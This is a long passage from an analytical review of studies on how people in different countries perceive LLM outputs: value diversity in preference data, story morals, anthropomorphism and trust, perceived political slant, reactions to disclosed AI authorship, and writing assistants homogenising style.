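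Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRISM's opening messages. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional of four answers. They tuned Llama models on those choices, then used GPT-4o to judge how often the tuned model's answers were more traditional than the original's. A result of 50 percent means that tuning did not make the model's answers more traditional.

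The study compared three ways of producing the four answers. In the first, one Llama model wrote each answer independently. In the second, the answers came from PRISM's 21 models. In the third, one Llama model wrote all four together after an instruction to "represent diverse values". The third method is a form of negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The model has its earlier answers in context, so after writing a secular reply it can write something different.

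The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

| Preference to learn | One model, independent answers (%) | 21 models (%) | One model, answers written together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
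| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |

Using 21 models hardly helped to detect readers' preferences, since the models mostly favour the same values. Writing the answers together helped a great deal, even for those values, because when every answer is secular, a preference for secular answers is hard to detect too. Readers have no other kind of answer to compare them with.

On the everyday prompts, this method raised coverage of traditional values from 15 to 60 percent and of survival values from 30 to 53 percent. If each independent answer has a 4 percent chance of covering traditional values, a developer would need about 23 of them to reach 60 percent. GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. All four independent replies begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. Of the four replies written together, one suggests starting the task for five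 minutes and another defends slowing down for a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues say the improvement holds for every tuning method and value, but their results contain an exception. When they gave the smaller Llama model ten example choices in its prompt instead of retraining it, answers written together taught survival values less well than the 21 models' answers (43 versus 49 percent). The experiment also uses GPT-4o as both rater and examiner. That is a fair way to test whether a model can learn a preference, but it can't show that devout people would like the result.

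The researchers call the evidence for their remedy weaker than the evidence for the problem, because they tested the remedy only on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Which values count as diverse still depends on the model under this method, and 40 percent of the sets contain no traditional answer. A model might also write the traditional answer as a caricature, and a religious reader who rejected it for sounding stilted would then be recorded as preferring secular answers.

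### Who answered, and what they were asked

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn, three of the four answers come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is an ordinary answer. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which PRISM's design did not allow.

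The dataset's participants are much less typical of their countries than those in the YouGov survey. They had to know some English, because the instructions were in English. In India, 69 percent were men and 74 percent were under 35. In France, half had at least some postgraduate education. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers offer smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

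The wording of the task also affects which preferences a dataset records. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured whether people favour answers that agree with the user. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. Some of the researchers had also worked on Community Alignment.

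The gap was widest when a user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, rated how agreeable the answers were. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages, whereas researchers wrote many of Community Alignment's prompts, and it is easier to accept a correction when it is aimed at someone else. The two groups also chose between different answers, so nobody can attribute the gap to nationality.

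Agarwal and colleagues criticise PRISM and Community Alignment for recording preferences between generic answers, because those preferences may reflect tone or length as much as values. In their own evaluation, they asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. That question addresses values more directly, but it doesn't measure which answer the person prefers. A Brazilian atheist can correctly identify a religious answer as typical of Brazil and still prefer the other one.

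### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

People's choices among ready-made answers reveal little about what they would have written themselves. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers to state a story's lesson in their own words. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that people with food should share it.

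Wu and Piper took the Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and machine-translated each summary into the other 13 languages. For each story in each language, three people living in a country that matched the language wrote the moral in one sentence, producing 588 morals in total.

The researchers compared the morals using embedding models, programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated the cosine similarity of the lists. When people wrote morals for the same story in different languages, the average similarity was 0.42. When they wrote in the same language, it was 0.011 higher, with a *p*-value of 0.054, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 5 percent of the time if language made no difference. A table in the appendix gives nearly the same gap, 0.010, but with a *p*-value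 of 0.005.

The effect is tiny whichever *p*-value is right. Similarities between individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so two readers in Poland differed almost as much as a reader in Poland and one in Egypt. Each moral also appears in 41 pairs, but the analysis has no term for the individual moral, so both *p*-values are probably too small.

The design may have hidden some cultural differences, because a machine-translated plot summary loses the narrator's voice and much of the detail that readers in different places might interpret differently. Wu and Piper found no significant difference between people who read a summary in its original language and those who read a translation. But only 14 of the 196 versions were originals, so this comparison could easily have missed a difference.

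Seven models wrote morals for the same summaries. Those by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled the human morals slightly more than the human morals resembled one another (0.47 against 0.43). But the models' morals varied much less between languages than the human ones did, with an average similarity across languages of 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Gemini. For a Dutch detective story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. A Czech reader of the same story wrote that even an old hand can make a mistake.

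Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural variety, but most of the missing variety seems to be between individuals. The comparison is between different people in each language and one model answering 14 times, and people who share a language differ nearly as much as people who don't.

### Values that a model labelled

Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with the values it expresses, chosen from ten basic values defined by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For four of these values, the table gives the percentage of morals that received the label.

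| Value | Labelled by | People's morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | GPT-4o | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 |
| Security | Gemini | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Achievement | GPT-4o | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Achievement | Gemini | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Hedonism | GPT-4o | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hedonism | Gemini | 9.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Power | GPT-4o | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Power | Gemini | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

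Wu and Piper conclude that models overuse widely shared values such as security and neglect the rarer values of power, achievement and hedonism. The labels support this for power and hedonism but not for achievement, which Gemini found more often in the models' morals than in the human ones. The two labellers' results also differ widely. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 36 percent of the human morals, while Gemini found none in only 5 percent. Models may also be better at recognising values in sentences written by models. Wu and Piper rightly treat the labels as a rough comparison.

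The instructions could also explain some of the difference. Wu and Piper told the models to produce a moral that reflects values "important and widely accepted in your culture", but asked people only for the central lesson. A model that followed its instructions would naturally avoid praising power or pleasure.

### Why did readers prefer GPT-4o's morals?

In the last part of the study, readers in all 14 languages saw one of five stories and chose which of two morals better captured its lesson. Some morals came from GPT-4o. Others came from people in the reader's own culture or another one, and were about the same story or a different one. Readers strongly preferred morals about the story they had seen and slightly preferred those from their own culture. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human moral, including those written about the same story by people from their own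 culture.

Each type of comparison had 210 judgements, giving a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the slight preference for one's own culture is much less certain than the preference for the right story. The study tested only GPT-4o's morals, so the result may not apply to other models.

Readers may have preferred GPT-4o's morals because they were more polished, but not because of spelling or grammar, since GPT-4o had corrected the human morals' grammar and all the morals in the survey went through translation. GPT-4o's morals often name two or three themes at once, and a sentence about justice, courage and loyalty has more chances to capture a central lesson than one about experienced people making mistakes. Length itself may also matter, as PRISM's participants rated longer answers somewhat higher.

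Another possibility is that GPT-4o writes a safe compromise that nobody would have written but most readers can accept. If three readers' own morals lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the centre is 0.58 from every corner. Each reader would therefore choose it over another reader's moral, even though it is nobody's first choice. The similarity scores fit this only partly. If many sentences all have a similarity of *c* to one another, each has a similarity of about √*c* to their average. For *c* = 0.43, that is 0.66. GPT-4o's morals reached 0.47, so they are closer to the average than a typical person's moral is, but still far from it.

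Readers may also have agreed with GPT-4o because its morals were better. The alternative was one sentence by one paid participant, who may have been in a hurry. The researchers had also replaced about 12 percent of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output, and some of those may have been written without AI and appealed to readers. Repeating the similarity analyses with the discarded morals gave the same pattern, but that doesn't show which morals readers would have chosen.

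The most likely explanation seems to be that readers liked both the polish of GPT-4o's answers and their middle-ground positions. Llama's ordinary answers were also popular in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where the alternatives came from Llama too, so people can favour a model's default style even when there are no human answers to compare it with. Neither result shows that readers share the values in the answer they picked. A follow-up could ask readers to write their own moral first, then choose between it, a stranger's and GPT-4o's, with all three of similar length. Readers who gave up their own moral for GPT-4o's would probably agree with it, while a preference for GPT-4o's over the stranger's but not over their own would suggest that they see it as a safe middle position.

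## Does the same chatbot seem equally human, trustworthy and neutral to everyone?

People who use a chatbot judge whether it seems human, whether they can rely on it and whether it takes sides, as well as judging what it writes. They can also think less of a text when they learn that a machine wrote it.

### Ten countries talk to GPT-4o

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to a machine. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of it, in which 3,500 people in ten countries talked with GPT-4o. In the first, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions.

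Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), and almost 68 percent chose 4 or 5. The countries fell into two clusters, with an average rating of 3.98 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

A gap of 0.69 points between groups of 600 and 500 people is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard deviation within each cluster was about 1.2 points, so cluster membership accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in ratings. Ratings also varied with age. Based on the paper's rounded coefficients, they peaked at about age 48, where they were roughly half a point higher than at age 20.

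The gap between clusters may not reflect how people see machines. People in some countries may choose high numbers more readily, whatever the question. The participants also read different texts, because GPT-4o wrote each conversation separately in the local survey language. Its writing may sound more natural in Portuguese than in Korean. Language can't be the whole explanation, though, since Nigerians and Americans both used English and ended up in different clusters.

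Across the ten countries, ratings tended to rise with cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of 0.52), but with so few countries a correlation that strong could easily be chance (*p* = 0.127).

### What makes a chatbot seem human

When asked directly, 75 percent of participants rated the chatbot as conscious. But when they described in their own words what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They more often wrote about how the conversation flowed (32.1 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4 percent), how fast it replied (22.5 percent) and whether it seemed authentic (18.4 percent). Intelligence came up in 8.8 percent of responses and empathy in 5.5 percent.

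The percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the responses into 38 categories, and two researchers who did the same for 100 participants often disagreed (their average agreement was 0.28, where 1 is perfect). But the gap between 75 percent and under 0.5 percent is far too large to come from errors in categorizing. Many people will probably call a chatbot conscious if a questionnaire offers them the word, even though they didn't think about consciousness during the conversation.

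Training data could also affect these cues, and so whether a chatbot seems human. A model trained on little text in a language may write stilted sentences in it, and speakers of that language may find it more machine-like. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not test this.

### Four versions of one chatbot

In the second study, the researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) and independently varied the chatbot's design and manner. The chatbot with a humanlike design had a person's name and a human emoji, used informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies, while the one with a machine-like design had a robot emoji and answered quickly and evenly. The chatbot with a sociable manner was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the one with a factual manner kept to the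 task.

The table shows how much more humanlike each version seemed than the plainest one, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Factual manner | Sociable manner |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like design | 0 (baseline) | +0.18 |
| Humanlike design | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The effects of the two changes add up, so each seems to work without the other. Neither change affected how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed to people.

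According to the paper's abstract, making the chatbot more humanlike "reliably increased anthropomorphism across all sampled countries". The estimates for individual countries are weaker. The version with both changes seemed significantly more humanlike in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

Nor do these results show that the effect is missing in the other three countries. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the standard error of a difference between two versions is

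$$1.2\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}}\approx 0.17.$$

An estimate has to be about twice its standard error, or 0.33 points, to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.39 points in every country, an estimate would pass that threshold only about six times in ten, so we would expect a significant effect in three or four of the six countries, and three showed one. The data are therefore consistent with the same effect in every country, but also with no effect in some.

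### More talk, but no more trust

To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot for real money. Each person started with 100 points and chose how many to send. The researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Someone who sent *x* points and got *y* back finished with

$$(100-x)+y.$$

A person who sent 40 points, for example, would give the chatbot 120. They would finish with 120 points if it returned 60, but only 60 if it returned nothing. Participants knew that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points.

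People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, and further tests ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Their stated trust did not rise overall either. They sent about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages to the most humanlike version, but that version also wrote more, which may have kept the conversation going.

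This is good evidence against the common worry that a friendlier chatbot automatically wins more trust, at least after a few minutes of small talk. It is weaker evidence about trust in advice, because someone who sends points to an opponent with an incentive to keep them is relying on its generosity, while a patient who asks about a drug has to judge whether the answer is correct. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to medical, financial or emotional topics.

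Brazil and Japan stood out in the country results. Brazilians who talked to more humanlike versions of the chatbot were more inclined to use it again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, people who got the humanlike design with the factual manner scored lower on all three. The researchers had mentioned that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people there more open to humanlike machines. After finding the reverse, they suggest that familiarity with such machines makes Japanese users quicker to notice inauthenticity. Both ideas are plausible, but between them they could explain either result, so the cultural explanation has not yet been tested.

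The researchers rightly call these country results exploratory. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 estimates. Even if the versions made no difference, about five estimates would look significant at the usual 5 percent level. These false positives could cluster in one country, because someone who likes a chatbot tends to rate it highly on several questions. The Japanese result also comes from only one of the three versions. That chatbot uses emojis and slang but shows no interest in the user, which might put people off in any country.

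### Left-leaning to both parties

Of these impressions, researchers have measured political slant on the largest scale, though only in the United States. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed Americans the answers side by side, without naming the models, and asked which way the answers leaned. The survey collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or about 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

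*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least.

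One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer from an Alibaba model favored abolition, based on fairness and the value of life, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged it left-leaning. An answer like this can be slanted by what it omits, even if all its facts are right.

The team repeated the survey in late summer 2025 with newer models. Andrew Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, seemed the furthest left, although Musk promotes it as a corrective to "woke" AI.

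Republicans still gave higher marks for quality to Republican-leaning answers than Democrats did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-leaning ones. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks to answers that seemed unslanted. The link between seeming unslanted and getting high marks is a correlation, so some of those answers may also have been better in other ways, such as covering more arguments.

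The original study also tried to reduce slant by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the resulting answers and rated them more highly. The drop in perceived slant was larger among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison notes that the neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Readers may have been responding partly to these signs of caution, whether or not the arguments had become more balanced.

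### Why perceived slant is not proof of slant

Agreement between the parties rules out one simple explanation, that only Republicans see a left-wing slant. It does not show that the answers lie left of some neutral point that holds for everyone. A simple model helps to explain why. Let *a* be an answer's position on a line from left (negative) to right (positive), and *m* the position that a reader regards as the middle. Then

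$$\text{perceived slant}=a-m.$$

Suppose an answer lies at −2 on a left-right scale where negative numbers are left. A Democrat who puts the middle at −1 perceives a slant of −1, and a Republican who puts it at 1 perceives a slant of −3. Both call the answer left-leaning, but the Republican sees more slant, as in the survey. A reader from a country where people put the middle at −2 would call the same answer neutral.

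The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that a model with a moderate international outlook could seem left-wing to Americans. It points out that even conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept a large public role in health care. The survey covered only Americans, so it measured slant relative to American opinion. That may be a sensible standard for a chatbot with American users, but it is not enough to show that the model itself is biased.

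People may also see an accurate sentence as slanted if their party disputes a well-established finding. Westwood, Grimmer and Andrew Hall don't think this explains their results, because most of their questions were about values and people in both parties saw the slant. But they caution against judging models by perceptions alone. Andrew Hall told Harrison that people can regard a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted, and that even a just-the-facts tone might come across as bias. A model that aims only to seem neutral can also hedge when it shouldn't. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini would not choose when asked whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had done more harm to society.

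An answer can also seem neutral because it has no content. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) gives the example of a refusal, which favours neither party but may satisfy nobody. It instead defines neutrality as approval from people on opposing sides of the issue. By that standard, an answer about abortion has to satisfy people for and against abortion, including Democrats who oppose it and Republicans who support it. This definition seems better suited to comparing countries, because "Democrat" and "Republican" mean nothing outside US politics, although people on both sides could still approve of a false answer they find comfortable.

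### How much of the slant comes from the instructions?

The answers in the Westwood study differed somewhat from what chatbot users would normally see, because the researchers had told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and leave the "essay" untitled. *The Washington Post* reused these instructions on newer models in June 2026 but cut the length to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. On the same measure, The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

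*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun that removed these conditions one at a time. The last step also dropped questions without a real partisan divide, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The first row gives the *Post*'s own figures.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments (%) | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments (%) |
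|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s test | 80 | 43 |
| No word limit | 62 | 17 |
| No writing instructions at all | 34 | 9 |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16 | 0 |

Much of the one-sidedness therefore came from the test. A model limited to 30 words has little room for a second argument. The word "essay" may also encourage a model to argue for one side, though the effect in the rerun was within the margin of error. The Westwood study allowed longer answers, so the word limit can't have inflated its results as much, but its other instructions might have inflated them.

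Some answers still leaned left under the most natural conditions. Language models rated 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions as showing at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 percent of Claude's, although most of the answers gave serious attention to both sides. The left lean that American readers perceive is therefore probably real by American standards, but its size depends heavily on the model and the question.

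### When readers no longer see the same answer

Outside a survey, a chatbot may adapt its answers to what it remembers about a user. Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

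That shift is very small, well under a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. Two language models judged the slant, and *AI's Political Architecture* warns that such judges often disagree with human readers. But the direction of the shift matters for interpreting complaints, because a Democrat and a Republican who disagree about ChatGPT's neutrality may be describing slightly different answers, as well as judging them by different standards.

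Nobody seems to have asked readers in several countries to judge the political slant of the same answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* mentions early results suggesting that the main kinds of political bias are similar across regions. Those results come from OpenAI's automated scoring of a model's answers, so they don't show what readers in each region consider politically neutral.

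### Learning that a machine wrote it

Participants in the trust game and the political surveys knew they were dealing with AI. Readers of an email or a condolence letter often don't know AI wrote it, and may find out later. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested how finding out affected 261 people in Japan.

Each participant read four short texts, which could include an apology, a news report or a passage from a novel, and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and a person had lightly corrected them. The researchers assigned the percentages at random, so any difference in ratings between percentages came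 from what readers believed about the text.

Participants rated an author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable the more of the text they were told AI had produced. Ratings for caring and likability fell most for letters of thanks, encouragement and friendship, by about half a point more per question than for descriptive texts, on a scale from −3 to 3. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had produced a tenth of it.

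The paper's coefficients show that AI use also lowered competence ratings for personal and persuasive writing, though by less than for descriptive writing. They therefore don't support the paper's statement that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in personal and persuasive texts.

Some comments show how strongly the label affected participants' reading. The most common complaints were that the author had lost credibility and that the style was mechanical or unnatural, although participants had just rated the same sentences. Some participants who were told that a text contained no AI praised the author's skill and sincerity, even though GPT-4o had written that text too. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) summarises a similar result for creative writing. People found the same text less authentic and less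 enjoyable if they thought AI had helped write it.

People who knew more about AI reacted less harshly in the Japanese study. Familiarity with AI varies between countries, so reactions could too, but Nakano and colleagues studied only Japanese participants and say that comparisons across cultures are still needed. Their results also concern people who pass off a machine's words as their own, whereas a user who asks a chatbot for comfort already knows that the reply comes from a machine and has no human author to feel let down by.

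### Recognising a machine by its missing culture

Some readers can usually recognize machine-written text without being told. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 native speakers of nine languages, all students or researchers in language technology, to tell human writing from the output of models such as GPT-4o. In most of the tests, they saw one human and one machine text on the same subject and had to pick the human one, so guessing would be right half the time. Their average accuracy was 87.6 percent.

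The annotators' accuracy varied greatly with the kind of text. They were almost always right about answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and about Russian news, but did no better than guessing on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and on tweets in Arabic dialects. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because they were trained on so much of it, while tweets may be too short to contain many clues.

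The annotators then described how they had told the texts apart. For Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Kazakh, they noted that the machine texts lacked the regional, cultural and religious nuances of human writing. The machine texts also contained fewer specific names, dates and places, had similar structures and a neutral or cheerful tone, and used more bullet points. Some included stray words from other languages.

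This fits the bland answers that Li and colleagues found when they traced dishes and clothes back to a corpus, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement because it relies on the annotators' own explanations of their choices. Nobody removed the cultural details from the human texts to see whether accuracy fell, and in many cases the formatting alone might have been enough for annotators to judge correctly.

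In a second round, the annotators wrote new prompts that asked the models for concrete details, varied structure and less formatting, and their accuracy fell to 72.5 percent on average. Some differences seemed harder to remove than others. The new Kazakh encyclopedia entries, for example, contained more names and dates but still lacked the cultural details that the annotators expected from a Kazakh writer. If the training data contains little about Kazakh life, a better prompt can only partly make up for it, although the study didn't examine any training data.

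The study covers nine languages but can't be used to compare cultures, because each language had different kinds of text and often a single annotator. The English texts were all reviews of scientific papers, which have little room for regional customs whoever writes them. So the fact that English isn't listed among the languages with missing nuance doesn't show that models write more like insiders in English. The study also left out ordinary readers, who would probably be worse at spotting machine text in any language.

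Ten annotators chose between human and machine versions of texts, and preferred the human one about half the time. They mostly favoured human writing where they could easily identify it. For the summaries and tweets that were harder to tell apart, they preferred machine text in at least two thirds of cases. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards fellow humans. Alternatively, human writing may be easiest to identify where it is clearly better. For example, the annotators found Chinese student essays more coherent and sincere than the machine versions.

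Questions about emotions were an exception to the preference for recognisable human writing. Three of the four annotators who compared human and machine answers to such questions from Zhihu preferred the machine's. Their comments suggest they did so because some of the human answers were unkind.

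## What does skewed text do to the people who read it and write with it?

Wang and colleagues' annotators could often recognise machine-written text by its lack of cultural detail. Some of that text now appears under a person's name, because email programs and word processors offer to finish people's sentences. The writer reads each suggestion first and decides how much of it to keep.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

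Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o. Whenever a writer in this group paused, the model suggested up to ten more words in grey, which the writer could accept with a keystroke or ignore by typing on.

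GPT-4o's suggestions tended to be Western until the writer typed something that suggested an Indian context. The first food it offered Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it offered was never the one the participant ended up writing about.

Indians and Americans both wrote faster with the assistant. The average time per task fell from 278 to 180 seconds in India and from 232 to 161 in the United States, and the difference in time saved could easily be due to chance. Yet the paper's abstract states that Americans gained more, because they scored higher on another measure, words per second divided by the number of accepted suggestions.

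This measure is hard to interpret because it includes the words people would have written anyway. Suppose one writer speeds up from 0.3 to 0.4 words per second with two suggestions, and another from 0.2 to 0.45 with five. Each suggestion adds 0.05 words per second for both writers, but the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.09. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if every suggestion helped them just as much.

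The paper also reports that Indians edited suggestions in significantly more tasks (63.5 against 59.4 percent), but its significance test treats 100 resamplings of the same essays as new data. Given the spread the paper reports, chance could easily produce a four-point gap.

### What a similarity score can show

On average, accepted suggestions made up 53 percent of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'. To test whether the two groups' writing converged, Agarwal and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding and calculated cosine similarities, as Wu and Piper did for story morals. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same subject was 0.48 when neither writer had the assistant and 0.54 when both did. Essays from the same country also became more alike.

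Such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to content. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and, separately, to their first 150. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, although the writers and topics were the same. The problem is worst with embedding models not trained to compare sentences, and in studies that compare text from different periods. The Indian–American experiment is much less prone to it, because it assigned people at random, used OpenAI's text-embedding model and produced essays of similar length in all four groups.

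A similarity score also can't show which group moved, because it is the same in both directions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. With the assistant, Indians' essays moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans' essays moved 0.12 closer to Indians', both small effects.

Some of that difference would arise even if GPT-4o's style lay exactly halfway between the two countries. On a scale where the average Indian essay is at 0 and the average American essay is at 10, GPT-4o would then be at 5. If writers moved towards the model in proportion to how much of its text they kept, Indians would move 2.65 units and Americans 2.1, because the Indians used the assistant more. The measured shifts are more unequal than this, which suggests that GPT-4o does lean towards American style.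 But the paper doesn't test whether one shift is larger than the other, and its *p*-values are too small because each essay appears in many pairs.

Vocabulary gives clearer evidence of which group's writing moved toward the other's. Indians repeated words more often than Americans did when writing without the assistant, but their vocabulary became as varied as the Americans' when they used it. The Americans' vocabulary hardly changed.

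The leave emails are the best evidence that the convergence went beyond mentions of pizza and Christmas. A simple classifier identified the writer's country for 83 percent of unassisted emails but only 60 percent of assisted ones, for which always guessing India would have scored 55 percent. Both groups may have ended up with GPT-4o's standard email, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the Indians wrote like Americans. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well".

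The researchers also read the Indian participants' essays. One person who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who wrote with the assistant, mentioned lamps and fireworks but accepted its suggested phrases about family gatherings and joyous celebrations. These examples show the kind of detail that can disappear, though they come from different people and the researchers chose them.

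It is much less certain that the assistant changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians who used the assistant named sushi as their favourite food, and none of those without it did. Indian public figures appeared in 44 percent of assisted essays and 54 percent of unassisted ones, but with only 36 assisted writers and 24 unassisted ones, that gap could be due to chance.

### Blunter Japanese, more apologetic Americans

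If assistants pull writers towards whatever style they offer, Americans should be susceptible too. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 employees in Japan and 89 in the United States. Each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft available. The researchers counted features such as hedges, apologies and polite request forms. Unaided, the Japanese used more of these than the Americans. The table shows how much each draft changed the count per 100 words.

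| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. Copying alone would produce most of this pattern. On average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so each email ended up close to the draft's style. A draft that already resembles someone's writing can't change it much. The result still matters because people mostly kept the unfamiliar drafts when they could have rewritten them.

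The shifts are probably larger than an ordinary email program would cause. For each situation, the researchers had three models write drafts from English and Japanese prompts, then used the most and least indirect of the six. Drafts from Japanese prompts were more indirect on average, so a worker in Osaka who asks in Japanese would usually get a draft closer to local custom than the experiment's direct one. The analysis also left out anyone who didn't request both drafts, which excluded 36 percent of the Americans but only 3 percent of the Japanese. Some of the excluded Americans said they preferred to write in their own words.

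### How speakers of ten Englishes rated ChatGPT

Neither writing experiment measured what recipients might think of such text. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) did ask readers about model output in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English: standard American and British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean.

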